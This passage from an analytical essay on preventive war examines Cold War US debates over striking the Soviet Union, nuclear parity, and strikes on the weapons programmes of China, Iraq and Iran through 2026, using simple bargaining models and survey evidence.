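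In these models, a state acts to protect an advantage only if the advantage would win the war. In the earlier two-round example, A attacked because its chance of winning was due to fall from 0.8 to 0.3. If its chance today were only 0.6, the left side of the condition for war would drop from 1.1 to 0.7 and A would keep the peace. The American atomic monopoly could wreck Soviet cities but not stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe, so the United States' chance of winning may have been closer to 0.6 than to 0.8.

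### After the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the United States could now foresee the end of its nuclear lead. That lead was still large in June 1950, when the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them. Soviet bombers could reach American cities only on one-way missions.

In April 1950, officials under Paul Nitze, head of the State Department's policy planning staff, set out the options in *NSC 68*, a paper for the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy. Nitze's group judged that American military capability was improving but falling behind the Soviet Union's. They warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to deliver a surprise atomic attack of great weight.

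Nitze's group rejected preventive war, although this was the kind of forecast that had led Moltke to favour it. It judged that the atomic bombs available would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia. A long war would follow, ruining the countries that the United States wanted to protect. Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and even more people in Western Europe would doubt that the war was just, so a victorious United States would struggle to build a stable order afterwards. The group made an exception for preemption, a counter-attack against an attack already under way or imminent.

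They recommended rapid rearmament instead, and their figures explain why they thought it would work:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Resources available in 1949 | $255 billion | $65 billion |
| Share spent on the military | 6% | 14% |
| Military spending | about $15 billion | about $9 billion |
| Possible share for military and related purposes in an emergency | 50% or more | about 50% |
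| Amount this would represent | about $128 billion or more | about $33 billion |

The dollar comparison overstates American strength, because the Soviet government got considerably more fighting value for each dollar. Even so, the United States had a large reserve of unused strength. In Copeland's terms, it led in economic power, so its military decline was reversible. German leaders in 1914 believed that time favoured Russia whatever they did, but Nitze's group aimed to postpone the dangerous date, which it put at 1954.

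The National Security Council paper NSC 68 also warned that if the United States did not rearm, and withdrew to the Western Hemisphere while the Soviet Union took control of Europe and Asia, many Americans might come to favour a surprise attack in a desperate attempt to restore the balance. It presented rearmament as the way to avoid preventive war, which would become more tempting as American power declined.

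Public advocacy peaked a few months later, after the Korean War began. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson, by then commandant of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the air force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him from his post. Gentile notes that the strategist Bernard Brodie later called preventive war a live issue in these years among a very small but earnest minority.

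### The last years of American superiority

In *Making Grand Strategy*, an essay based largely on his earlier study "A 'Wasting Asset'", Trachtenberg (1999) argues that NSC 68 aimed far beyond a defensive balance, seeking so much military power that the Soviet Union would have to retreat from territory it controlled. Rearmament took two years to transform the balance, and by then the Truman administration was about to leave office.

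American strength was therefore greater in 1953 than in 1950, while the Soviet Union was closer to having a large nuclear force. The bargaining models imply that the temptation to fight should have been strongest around this time, since the United States had more to gain from an early war and less time left to use its advantage. The record partly supports this. David Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) describes how a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the option in 1954 of deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious threat. The army chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected strongly.

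President Eisenhower had mixed views on preventive war. In September 1953 he wrote to Dulles that the endless cost of deterrence might drive the country to war. Dulles had just suggested a major effort to relax tensions with the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower was considering what would follow if Soviet leaders refused every form of arms control. A few months earlier, during a review of strategic options, he had listened to the case for pushing back Soviet power even at a substantial risk of general war. He wrote in a note to himself that global war as a defence of freedom was almost a contradiction in terms.

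Minutes of the National Security Council (1954) for 24 November record a warning from Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that once the Soviet Union had enough nuclear weapons, the United States could no longer count on Soviet fear of war. Radford said the Chiefs could promise victory before that point but not after it. He believed the United States had only a limited time to reach an accommodation, and he expected a showdown by 1959 or 1960 if it kept merely reacting to Communist moves.

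Dulles agreed that the American position was generally deteriorating only with respect to the approaching nuclear balance. He then asked how anyone could prevent that balance without going to war with the Soviet Union. He argued that only action against Russia itself would make a difference, not action in Indochina or even China, and pointed out that the Chiefs had not proposed any against Russia. Radford had described the motive for a preventive war without recommending one. Eisenhower was impatient with the discussion. He remarked that if the American position was going to be as bad as Radford said, the Soviet Union would have no need to fight.

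The meeting led to NSC 5440, a draft policy by the National Security Council's planning board dated December 1954. The board expected the Soviet Union to be able to strike a crippling blow at the United States within about five years. It saw no way to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces except by agreement or large-scale military action, and it considered starting such action unacceptable to both the United States and its main allies. The draft therefore stated that they "must reject the concept of preventive war or acts intended to provoke war". The Council adopted a revised policy as NSC 5501 in January 1955.

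The planners still feared decline when they wrote this. They forecast a large and adverse shift, identified the only military means of stopping it, and rejected that means. A passage still in brackets in the draft gives another reason for doing so. If American readiness for preventive war convinced Soviet leaders that the United States was bent on war, they might feel that they had to launch a preemptive or preventive attack themselves.

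Eisenhower and his advisers rejected a war to stop a future shift in power, but Eisenhower kept the option to use nuclear weapons first. A White House (1954) memorandum of 8 December records that he insisted on keeping the freedom to initiate their use if American forces in Europe came under threat.

Scholars still dispute how close the great powers came to preventive war. In *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), Robert Jervis summarises Trachtenberg's view that the preventive impulse was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars realised. Richard Betts credits Trachtenberg with changing his mind because of the documents, but thinks he gives too little weight to the difference between preemptive and preventive war and to the reasons against the latter. The minutes of November 1954 support both views. Senior officials openly discussed a closing window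 of opportunity, but no one present asked for a war to exploit it.

### Parity as a plateau

From the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were in rough strategic parity, the clearest long plateau between nuclear rivals. The Soviet Union passed the American total of 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles around 1970. An interim agreement in 1972 froze the number of missile launchers on both sides, leaving the Soviet Union with more missiles and the United States with more bombers and more warheads on its missiles. Neither country could expect to attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation.

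The word "parity" hides a lot of movement. The historical estimates of Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen in *Global Nuclear Weapons Inventories, 1945–2010* give these approximate totals, which include short-range weapons:

| | 1955 | 1965 | 1975 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American warheads | 2,400 | 31,100 | 27,500 | 23,400 |
| Soviet warheads | 200 | 6,100 | 19,100 | 39,200 |
| American share of the total | 92% | 84% | 59% | 37% |

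The American share of warheads fell by more than 20 percentage points in each of the last two decades, so relative power would not have plateaued if it had depended on warhead counts. It stayed roughly level because each side could destroy the other regardless of which had more. Much of the apparent calming effect of a flat balance may therefore come from the destructiveness of the weapons that kept it flat.

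Powell's condition for war after a single shift, Δ(1 − d) > d, separates the two effects. A plateau reduces Δ, the change in the rival's chance of victory, to zero. Mutual destruction raises d, the share of all benefits that war would destroy. Either is enough to prevent a preventive war. To tell which one ended the talk of war, one would need periods in which only one of them was present:

| | United States could expect to survive a war | Both sides could expect devastation |
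|---|---|---|
| Soviet strength rising quickly | 1949–1954: officials debate preventive war and reject it | Late 1950s to late 1960s: little serious discussion of it |
| Rough parity | No Cold War example | 1970s and 1980s: little serious discussion of it |

The dates favour fear of destruction as the explanation. US officials had stopped seriously considering preventive war against the Soviet Union by 1955, when the United States still had about twelve times as many warheads and expected the balance to keep moving against it. Parity was more than a decade away. President John F. Kennedy said in June 1963 that the United States would never start a war, as Bacevich recounts in *Tailors to the Emperor*, and President Ronald Reagan gave a similar assurance in 1983. Such public promises are easy to make, and Kennedy's administration was then studying ways to stop China's nuclear programme, by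 force if necessary. This contrast with the Soviet case fits the explanation from destruction, because China could not yet retaliate against American cities, but it would also fit an explanation based on power shifts, because China was about to gain its first nuclear weapon.

A better test came in the late 1970s, when some American analysts believed that the plateau was ending. Nitze and others warned that new Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American land-based missiles in a first strike, opening a "window of vulnerability". Their fear of decline resembled that of 1950, but they proposed building new missiles and spending more on defence. The Soviet Union could have responded to any American attack with a force able to destroy the United States many times over.

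The threat of destruction does not fully explain why American officials rejected preventive war. Nitze's group rejected it in 1950, before the Soviet Union could do great damage to American territory, and expected Western Europe to suffer the worst of the destruction. The group also gave moral and political reasons that would have applied even if the war had done little damage. At the end of 1954, planners were still only forecasting that the Soviet Union would be able to cripple the United States. The prospect of devastation influenced policy before the Soviet Union was fully able to inflict it, and it added to existing objections.

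The case for the flat balance is stronger than the dates suggest if the balance is measured by what mattered to the leaders. Radford feared the point at which Soviet forces could answer an American attack with overwhelming force. Once they could, war could no longer prevent it. The preventive motive would then have faded by the early 1960s because the important shift was over, even though the Soviet arsenal was still growing. On this reading, the plateau began well before numerical parity. This still doesn't explain the rejection of preventive war in 1954, when the shift was under way.

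The record of crises also gives some support to the idea that a flat balance of power helped calm relations. Soviet leaders pressed the Western powers over Berlin between 1958 and 1961 and put missiles in Cuba in 1962, when each side could already do terrible damage to the other but the balance was still moving. The period of parity had dangerous moments, including an American nuclear alert during the 1973 Middle East war, but none as serious as the Cuban missile crisis. If the threat of destruction had been enough to calm relations, the earlier crises should have been milder.

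Political settlement is a rival explanation for the calmer years. Trachtenberg places Germany's status and power at the centre of the Cold War, and quotes the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko calling it "problem number one" in 1963. Treaties and agreements between 1970 and 1972 settled much of the dispute over Germany and Berlin. Both governments then had less to fight over, and so less reason to run risks, regardless of the balance of power.

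Parity may also have eased the burden that worried Eisenhower in 1953. American defence spending fell from about 14% of national output that year to about 5% by the late 1970s. The main causes were economic growth and the end of the wars in Korea and Vietnam, but the agreements of 1972 helped to limit one part of the arms race. A plateau that both sides accept can make deterrence cheap enough to sustain, which removes a reason for war that can exist even when neither side expects the balance of power to shift.

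Neither government was confident that the plateau would last. The planners of 1954 had already noted that mutual deterrence could fail if a technical breakthrough led Soviet leaders to believe they could destroy the United States without effective retaliation. In 1972 the two governments limited missile defences by treaty, partly because a working defence would have let one side attack and survive. In the 1983 speech in which Reagan gave his assurance that the United States would not start fights, he also proposed a new missile defence programme. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, denounced the programme as an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union. He did not respond with a preventive war, and his country could still have destroyed the United States while the defences were only a plan. A technology that removed the power to retaliate would have brought back the problem Radford described, which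 is why later strategists ask whether AI could remove that power.

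## Strikes on weapons programmes that were advancing, stalled or already stopped

By the 1960s the Soviet Union could answer an American attack by destroying the United States, so preventive war was hardly an option. A state still working on its first nuclear weapon has no such protection, and a stronger rival may hope to wreck the programme in a few nights of bombing. American and Israeli leaders have considered such strikes several times. The programmes in the four cases below were at very different stages, which the leaders sometimes misjudged.

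| | China, 1963–64 | Iraq, 1981 | Iraq, 2003 | Iran, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the programme | Close to a first test | A reactor nearly complete, no organised weapons effort | Stopped since 1991 | Enrichment advancing until June 2025, then apparently stalled |
| What the attacker believed | A test was coming, date uncertain | Bombs would follow once the reactor ran | Work had resumed in secret | Iran was months from a bomb if it chose to build one |
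| Wider balance | United States far stronger | Iraq tied down by war with Iran | United States far stronger | Iran's allies and air defences badly weakened |
| Decision | No attack | Air raid | Invasion | Two air campaigns |
| Result | Chinese test in October 1964 | Reactor destroyed, secret weapons programme begun | No active programme to destroy | Some months' delay, uranium unaccounted for |

### China's advance towards a test

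President John F. Kennedy thought that a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to trace how his administration, and then Lyndon Johnson's, considered using force to prevent it. The United States had an enormous nuclear arsenal and bases within reach of China, which had neither nuclear weapons nor a means of striking American territory.

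In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban, from sabotage and blockade to conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, called overt force unrealistic because China might retaliate, and might not keep to a ban it signed under pressure. He thought the prospects would be much better with Soviet help or approval. In July Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, who replied that the bomb would make China more restrained.

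Acting alone looked harder the more closely officials studied it. By December 1963 the Chiefs had a plan for a conventional air attack, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack. Taiwan's government had proposed a commando raid. Kennedy, wary of another failure like the Bay of Pigs landing, had asked whether the Chinese would shoot down the planes carrying the commandos.

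Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, concluded in October 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia for the indefinite future. He reasoned that China was very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless it came under serious attack, because American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach America. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), he thought that even intercontinental missiles would not remove this asymmetry. In terms of the bargaining models, he accepted that the programme was advancing but expected it to shift power only slightly.

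In his second study, in April 1964, he estimated that an attack would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. The United States might also have missed some of the targets. The main benefit would be to remove India's most immediate reason for building a bomb, and perhaps Japan's.

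Some officials thought he was too relaxed. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, complained that a summary of his views played down the political consequences of a Chinese bomb. George Rathjens, an arms control official, later argued that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China. His argument was reasonable, because a small arsenal can deter a much larger one once its missiles can reach the other country. But that danger was many years away in 1964, so there was little reason to strike before the first test.

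On 15 September 1964 President Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China's nuclear test happen rather than launch an unprovoked attack alone. They kept open the possibility of bombing the nuclear sites if war broke out for another reason, and of acting jointly with Moscow, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador showed no interest in joint action. Johnson was also seven weeks from an election in which he was running as the candidate of peace. Burr and Richelson think this probably made inaction more attractive, but they cannot say whether it was decisive.

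American intelligence had misread the programme throughout. The air force warned in February 1961 that China might test a bomb later that year, as Burr and Richelson (2001) show in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*. By August 1964 analysts were making the opposite mistake. They could see a test tower at Lop Nur in western China, but they expected no test before the end of the year because they assumed that the bomb would use plutonium and that China had too little of it. A plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had said might be impossible to complete, had been producing highly enriched uranium since January, and China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October. One of the more feasible options in Johnson's study was a sabotage raid on Baotou, where analysts believed China had a plutonium reactor, but this would have left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou untouched.

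China declared that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and it did not use its new nuclear status to attack its neighbours. Burr and Richelson conclude that bombing the programme would have done far more harm than good. In 1965 alarmed navy officials, including Paul Nitze, proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s. By then President Richard Nixon had visited Beijing, and the United States and China were cooperating against the Soviet Union.

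Holding back also had drawbacks. India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962, tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan built its own weapons in response. Fuhrmann quotes the political scientist John Mueller, who thinks the spread of nuclear weapons has had remarkably limited consequences. If Mueller is right, the power shifts that leaders feared in these cases were smaller than they looked.

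### Israel's raid on Osirak

Osirak was a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for bombs. His government expected the reactor to start operating within months, and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Begin also faced an election on 30 June 1981 and doubted that his opponents would act if they won. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June.

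Begin's deadline therefore depended on when the reactor would become too dangerous to bomb, rather than when Iraq would have a weapon. The wider balance of power also favoured an attack, because Iraq was at war with Iran and could hardly open another front against Israel. Iranian aircraft had already bombed the site in September 1980.

Iraq was probably much further from a bomb than Begin thought. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* finds that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012), a column republished by Hot Air, summarises his argument that even if Iraqi scientists had escaped detection, they would have needed several years, perhaps until well into the 1990s, to produce plutonium for a single bomb. French technicians worked at the site and international inspectors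 visited it regularly, so secret production would have been difficult.

Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses Iraqi sources to show that the raid prompted Iraq to begin a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route, uranium enrichment. The new programme was very inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability.

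A strike can thus make a bomb harder to build and still lead a government to finish it sooner. Suppose a weapon requires 100 units of work and a half-hearted programme does 5 units a year, so it would need 20 years. A strike closes the easiest route and raises the requirement to 150 units, but the government now does 15 units a year and finishes in 10 years.

*The Begin Doctrine*, a study from the Israeli security institute INSS, takes the opposite view of the raid, crediting the strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 with much longer delays than technical problems alone would have caused. For Iraq, the argument depends on what Saddam would have done if the reactor had survived. The war with Iran gave him a strong reason to want nuclear weapons, so he might have started a secret programme even without the raid, and had the reactor's plutonium as well. Braut-Hegghammer's finding that no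 weapons programme existed before the raid makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The raid's reputation also owes a lot to a later mistake by Saddam. He invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the resulting war, after which inspectors dismantled his nuclear programme and were surprised by its size. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* argues that he might have had a bomb if he had waited a few more years to invade. The delay from the raid was long enough only because Saddam started another war before his scientists had finished.

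### Iraq's twelve-year plateau

Iraq ended its nuclear weapons programme, Washington's main concern, in 1991 and had not restarted it when the United States invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reached this conclusion in 2004 and also found that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Saddam still hoped to resume work once international sanctions ended, and he had kept some of the expertise.

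Before the 2003 invasion, American leaders believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Most US intelligence agencies agreed in an estimate of October 2002, which judged that Iraq would probably have a weapon within the decade if left unchecked. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. The main physical evidence was aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium and the Energy Department's specialists thought were for rockets. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, reported that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

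The history of Osirak helps explain why so few officials believed in the plateau. Before 1991, analysts had underestimated the covert programme that followed the Israeli raid. An official American commission found in 2005 that this experience had led them to want evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons, rather than evidence that it did. Saddam added to the doubt by staying ambiguous, partly because he wanted Iran to fear him.

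The more a government trusts weapons inspectors, the more it should be reassured when they find nothing. Suppose its leaders think a rival is 70% likely to have a secret programme, and inspectors search for it and find nothing.

| Chance that inspectors would find a real programme | Leaders' belief in a programme after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 60% | 48% |
| 90% | 19% |

Vice President Dick Cheney and other senior officials argued in public that inspections of Iraq could give false comfort, which put them near the top of this table. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they were also less willing to accept a small chance of disaster. President George W. Bush said in October 2002 that the United States could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. This resembles the situation in Debs and Monteiro's model, where fear of a hidden programme leads to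 attacks on states that have none.

Historians still argue about how much the nuclear fear mattered. Some members of the administration had wanted to overthrow Saddam since the 1990s, and others hoped to spread democracy or to end a costly policy of containment, the motive Coe stresses. Iraq was also weak, with an army less than half its 1990 size, and American planners expected a short campaign. If those reasons were decisive, proof of the plateau might not have stopped the war, but it would have removed the argument that persuaded much of Congress and the public. The United States won quickly, found no active programme, and then fought an insurgency for years. The fighting killed nearly 4,500 Americans and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

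### Iran before June 2025

Uranium for weapons is usually enriched to about 90% uranium-235, an isotope that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. A nuclear agreement in 2015 limited Iran to 3.67%. Iran began enriching to 60% in 2021, after the United States had left the agreement. By the standard formula for enrichment work, reaching 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach 90%, because most of the effort goes into the early stages.

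According to the IAEA, Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% grew from about 182 kg in late October 2024 to 275 kg in February 2025, 409 kg in May and 441 kg on 13 June. The last amount would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

By early 2025 Iran's weapons work had been stopped for two decades, while its enrichment of uranium was advancing fast. In March the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate that American agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She also said that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, a Reuters report published by Ynet, adds that the agencies thought Iran could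 probably make a bomb three to six months after deciding to do so.

The regional balance had meanwhile turned sharply against Iran. In the autumn of 2024 Israel killed the leader of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in Lebanon, and destroyed much of the group's arsenal. Israeli aircraft disabled many of Iran's best air defences in October, and in December rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, Iran's ally in Syria. Messmer (2024), in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme*, thought Israel might now have the advantage, but she cited Osirak as a warning about miscalculation.

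Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran was taking steps to turn its uranium into weapons and could have a weapon within months or a year. On 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and a ceasefire followed two days later. American agencies had estimated that Iran would need three to six months to build a weapon. They then raised that estimate to between nine months and a year.

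### Fear of later strength and present opportunity

A government may attack because it fears that its rival will be stronger later, or because the rival is unusually weak now. A plateau in the rival's weapons programme removes the first reason but not the second. It may even prolong the rival's weakness, because the rival still has no weapon that could deter an attack.

The earlier two-round game shows how the motives combine. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, state A attacks when twice its chance of winning today, minus its chance of winning later, minus 0.2, is greater than 1.

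| Situation | A's chance today | A's chance later | Left side of the condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady balance | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | no war |
| Rival will grow stronger | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | no war |
| Rival is weak and will stay weak | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | no war |
| Rival is weak but will recover | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | no war |
| Rival is weak but will become much stronger | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 | war |
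| Rival is extremely weak but will recover | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.10 | war |

If the rival stays weak, A has no reason to hurry, because it can get what it wants by bargaining. In the last row, the rival only returns to its earlier strength. Over many years the balance of power would look steady except for a brief dip, but that dip alone is enough to cause war. A plateau in a rival's long-run power therefore does not protect against war while the rival is recovering from a setback.

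The game assumes that the weaker side will give up a lot to avoid an attack. Iran refused to end enrichment, and some of its opponents wanted the government to fall, which no government will agree to. In such a dispute, even lasting weakness can lead to an attack.

Israel had both motives when it attacked Iran in June 2025. The timing suggests opportunity. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60% for four years and had held enough for one bomb since 2022, yet Israel attacked only after Hezbollah's defeat and the damage to Iran's air defences. But Iran's stockpile also more than doubled in the eight months before the attack, so the fear had grown too. Netanyahu said that he had ordered preparations in November 2024 because he expected Iran to hurry towards a bomb after losing its allies. If he was right, Iran's weakness made it both easier to attack and more dangerous to leave alone.

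### The second attack on Iran

The attack of February 2026 makes the motives easier to tell apart, because Iran's nuclear programme appeared to have stalled. In *Iran is at work on missile and nuclear sites, satellite images show*, republished by The Spokesman-Review, New York Times reporters examined satellite images of about two dozen sites. They found that Iran had repaired a dozen or more missile facilities but made only limited repairs at its main nuclear sites. The three main enrichment sites appeared inoperative, and Western and Israeli officials saw few signs of progress towards enriching uranium again or making a warhead.

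Nobody could confirm this from the ground because Iran had barred inspectors from the bombed sites since June. The IAEA did not know the size or location of the uranium stockpile on 27 February, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all enrichment* (2026). The agency had seen regular vehicle traffic near the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored some of the material. American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February without reaching a deal, and the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February.

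Iran's missiles offer one explanation that fits preventive logic. A specialist told the New York Times that the threat of missile attack was one of Iran's few ways to deter further strikes on its nuclear sites. As Iran rebuilt its missile force, attacking it again would have become riskier, even if it had stopped enriching uranium. Ynet reported that a White House spokeswoman argued similarly afterwards, describing Iran's arms industry as a shield behind which it had pursued a nuclear weapon. By this reasoning, the United States and Israel were losing the option of attacking later.

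President Donald Trump also gave a reason for striking Iran that had little to do with any recent change. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "should have been done 47 years" earlier, which dates the problem to the Islamic revolution of 1979. He said that he wanted to keep nuclear weapons from "lunatics". A leader who thinks this way objects to who governs the rival, so a forecast that its power will level off will not reassure him much.

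Ynet reported that after two months of war, American agencies still thought Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, the same estimate as the previous summer. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the campaign had hit nearly 80% of Iran's nuclear industrial base, according to The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly rebuilding sites* (2026). Both statements can be true because the campaign concentrated on conventional targets and Iran probably still had its highly enriched uranium. Destroying more factories adds little time if the most laborious step is already complete.

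By July Iran was rebuilding some sites. The Indian Express' *Is Iran rebuilding it's nuclear facilities razed by US?* (2026) describes workers preparing to seal bomb holes with reinforced concrete at Taleghan 2, an underground site that analysts associate with nuclear weapons research. CNN found similar work at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz, but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz itself, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*. An Israeli official quoted by The Times of Israel thought Iran could rebuild almost everything the bombing had hit. Hardliners in Iran had begun to call openly for a nuclear bomb, and Hindustan Times' *Iran nuclear program* reports that Khamenei's death and the war strengthened them.

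As of its latest report, on 13 November 2026, the IAEA still cannot account for 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material, and it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of it (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). The agency has never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, one day before the bombing began. The plant's exact location is unconfirmed (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*). In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

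The war had not ended by early December 2026. A truce in April and a memorandum in June had both failed. The United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran was keeping much of the world's oil traffic out of the Strait of Hormuz and had attacked American allies and data centres. American analysts concluded in July that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). By September they believed that Iran's leaders had come to understand their own military strengths better, including their hold over the strait, as Ynet reported in *US intelligence* (2026). The attack had seemed attractive because Iran was expected to be weak, and that forecast was partly wrong.

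A third attack remains possible. ETV Bharat's *Netanyahu Backed Off From Striking Iran This Week* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites regional officials who said that Netanyahu had come close to new strikes but had failed to win American support. He had lost his majority in October, and renewed fighting might have let him stay in office leading an emergency government. His office called the report false. On 4 December Trump said that Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Israel's political calendar could affect the timing of an attack more than any activity in Iran's tunnels.

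### Detection, opportunity and delay

An attack can lengthen the time a rival needs to build a weapon and still leave the attacker with less warning. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, and IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium. If Iran needed three to six months to build a bomb and inspectors would have noticed missing material within one month, other states had two to five months to respond. After the strikes, Iran needed nine to twelve months, but inspectors had no access to the key sites for the next seventeen months. A secret effort that began in the summer of 2025 could in principle have produced a bomb in that time. American and Israeli intelligence have other ways of watching Iran, so this calculation overstates the danger, but they would still have to find a small stock of material in a large country with many tunnels.

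The same trade-off appeared in Iraq. The 1981 raid led Iraq to replace a reactor that foreigners could visit with a programme that they did not know about. Its discovery in 1991 shocked analysts and made them too suspicious in 2002. Such secrecy makes a plateau less likely to calm a rivalry. Each attack, or credible threat of one, gives the target a reason to hide its programme, and a hidden programme looks much the same to outsiders whether it is advancing or stalled.

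Iraq and Iran were both weak when they were attacked. But China was also weak in 1964, and the United States did not attack it. American officials worried about a Chinese response against Taiwan, the war in Vietnam and Moscow, and many had come to expect little harm from a Chinese bomb. Weakness therefore made attacks easier but not certain. There are too few cases to estimate how often a vulnerable rival escapes attack, especially since governments rarely publish the plans they drop.

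As for durability, Robert Johnson's prediction that China would rebuild underground describes later targets well. INSS notes that Israel's enemies learned from the raids on Iraq and Syria and made their facilities harder to destroy. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said in November 2026 that Iran had built underground because of American and Israeli threats (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes may halt a programme temporarily while giving the attacker a false sense of security, and that the risk is greater when the target already has advanced skills.

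In a column on Iran, Braut-Hegghammer writes that an attacker can use the time it gains for more strikes, containment or regime change, and she thinks all three failed in Iraq between 1991 and 2003. This is too harsh on containment, because Iraq did not rebuild its nuclear programme in those years, even though sanctions were eroding. Inspectors had dismantled the programme after Iraq lost a war, and this lasted longer than anything bombing achieved in the other cases. The weakness of containment was that other governments could know it was working only if inspectors were in the country and trusted. Iran has said it will not resume normal inspections while the threat of attack continues, so it currently has no way to prove that its programme has stood still since June 2025, if it has.

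## Survey experiments and crisis games

When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Iran was hostile, unusually weak and enriching uranium quickly, so historians cannot say how much each factor mattered. An experimenter can change one feature of a rival, keep the others fixed and compare what people choose.

### The same weapon in different hands

*Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks 2013) reports a survey experiment conducted in the United States and Britain. Respondents read about a country on the brink of developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support a military strike against it. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. In both samples, support was more than ten percentage points lower when the country was a democracy. Respondents found a democracy less threatening and thought it less moral to attack one. Their expectations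 about a strike's downsides or its chance of success explained little of the difference.

Since the weapon was the same in every version, respondents were reacting mainly to what they thought the country would do with it. This fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that the nuclear programmes of highly autocratic governments were more likely to be targeted. It fits Fearon's model less well, since in that model a rising state will demand more later whatever its intentions. But every respondent read about a country that was about to gain power, so the experiment does not measure how far support would fall if the programme had stalled.

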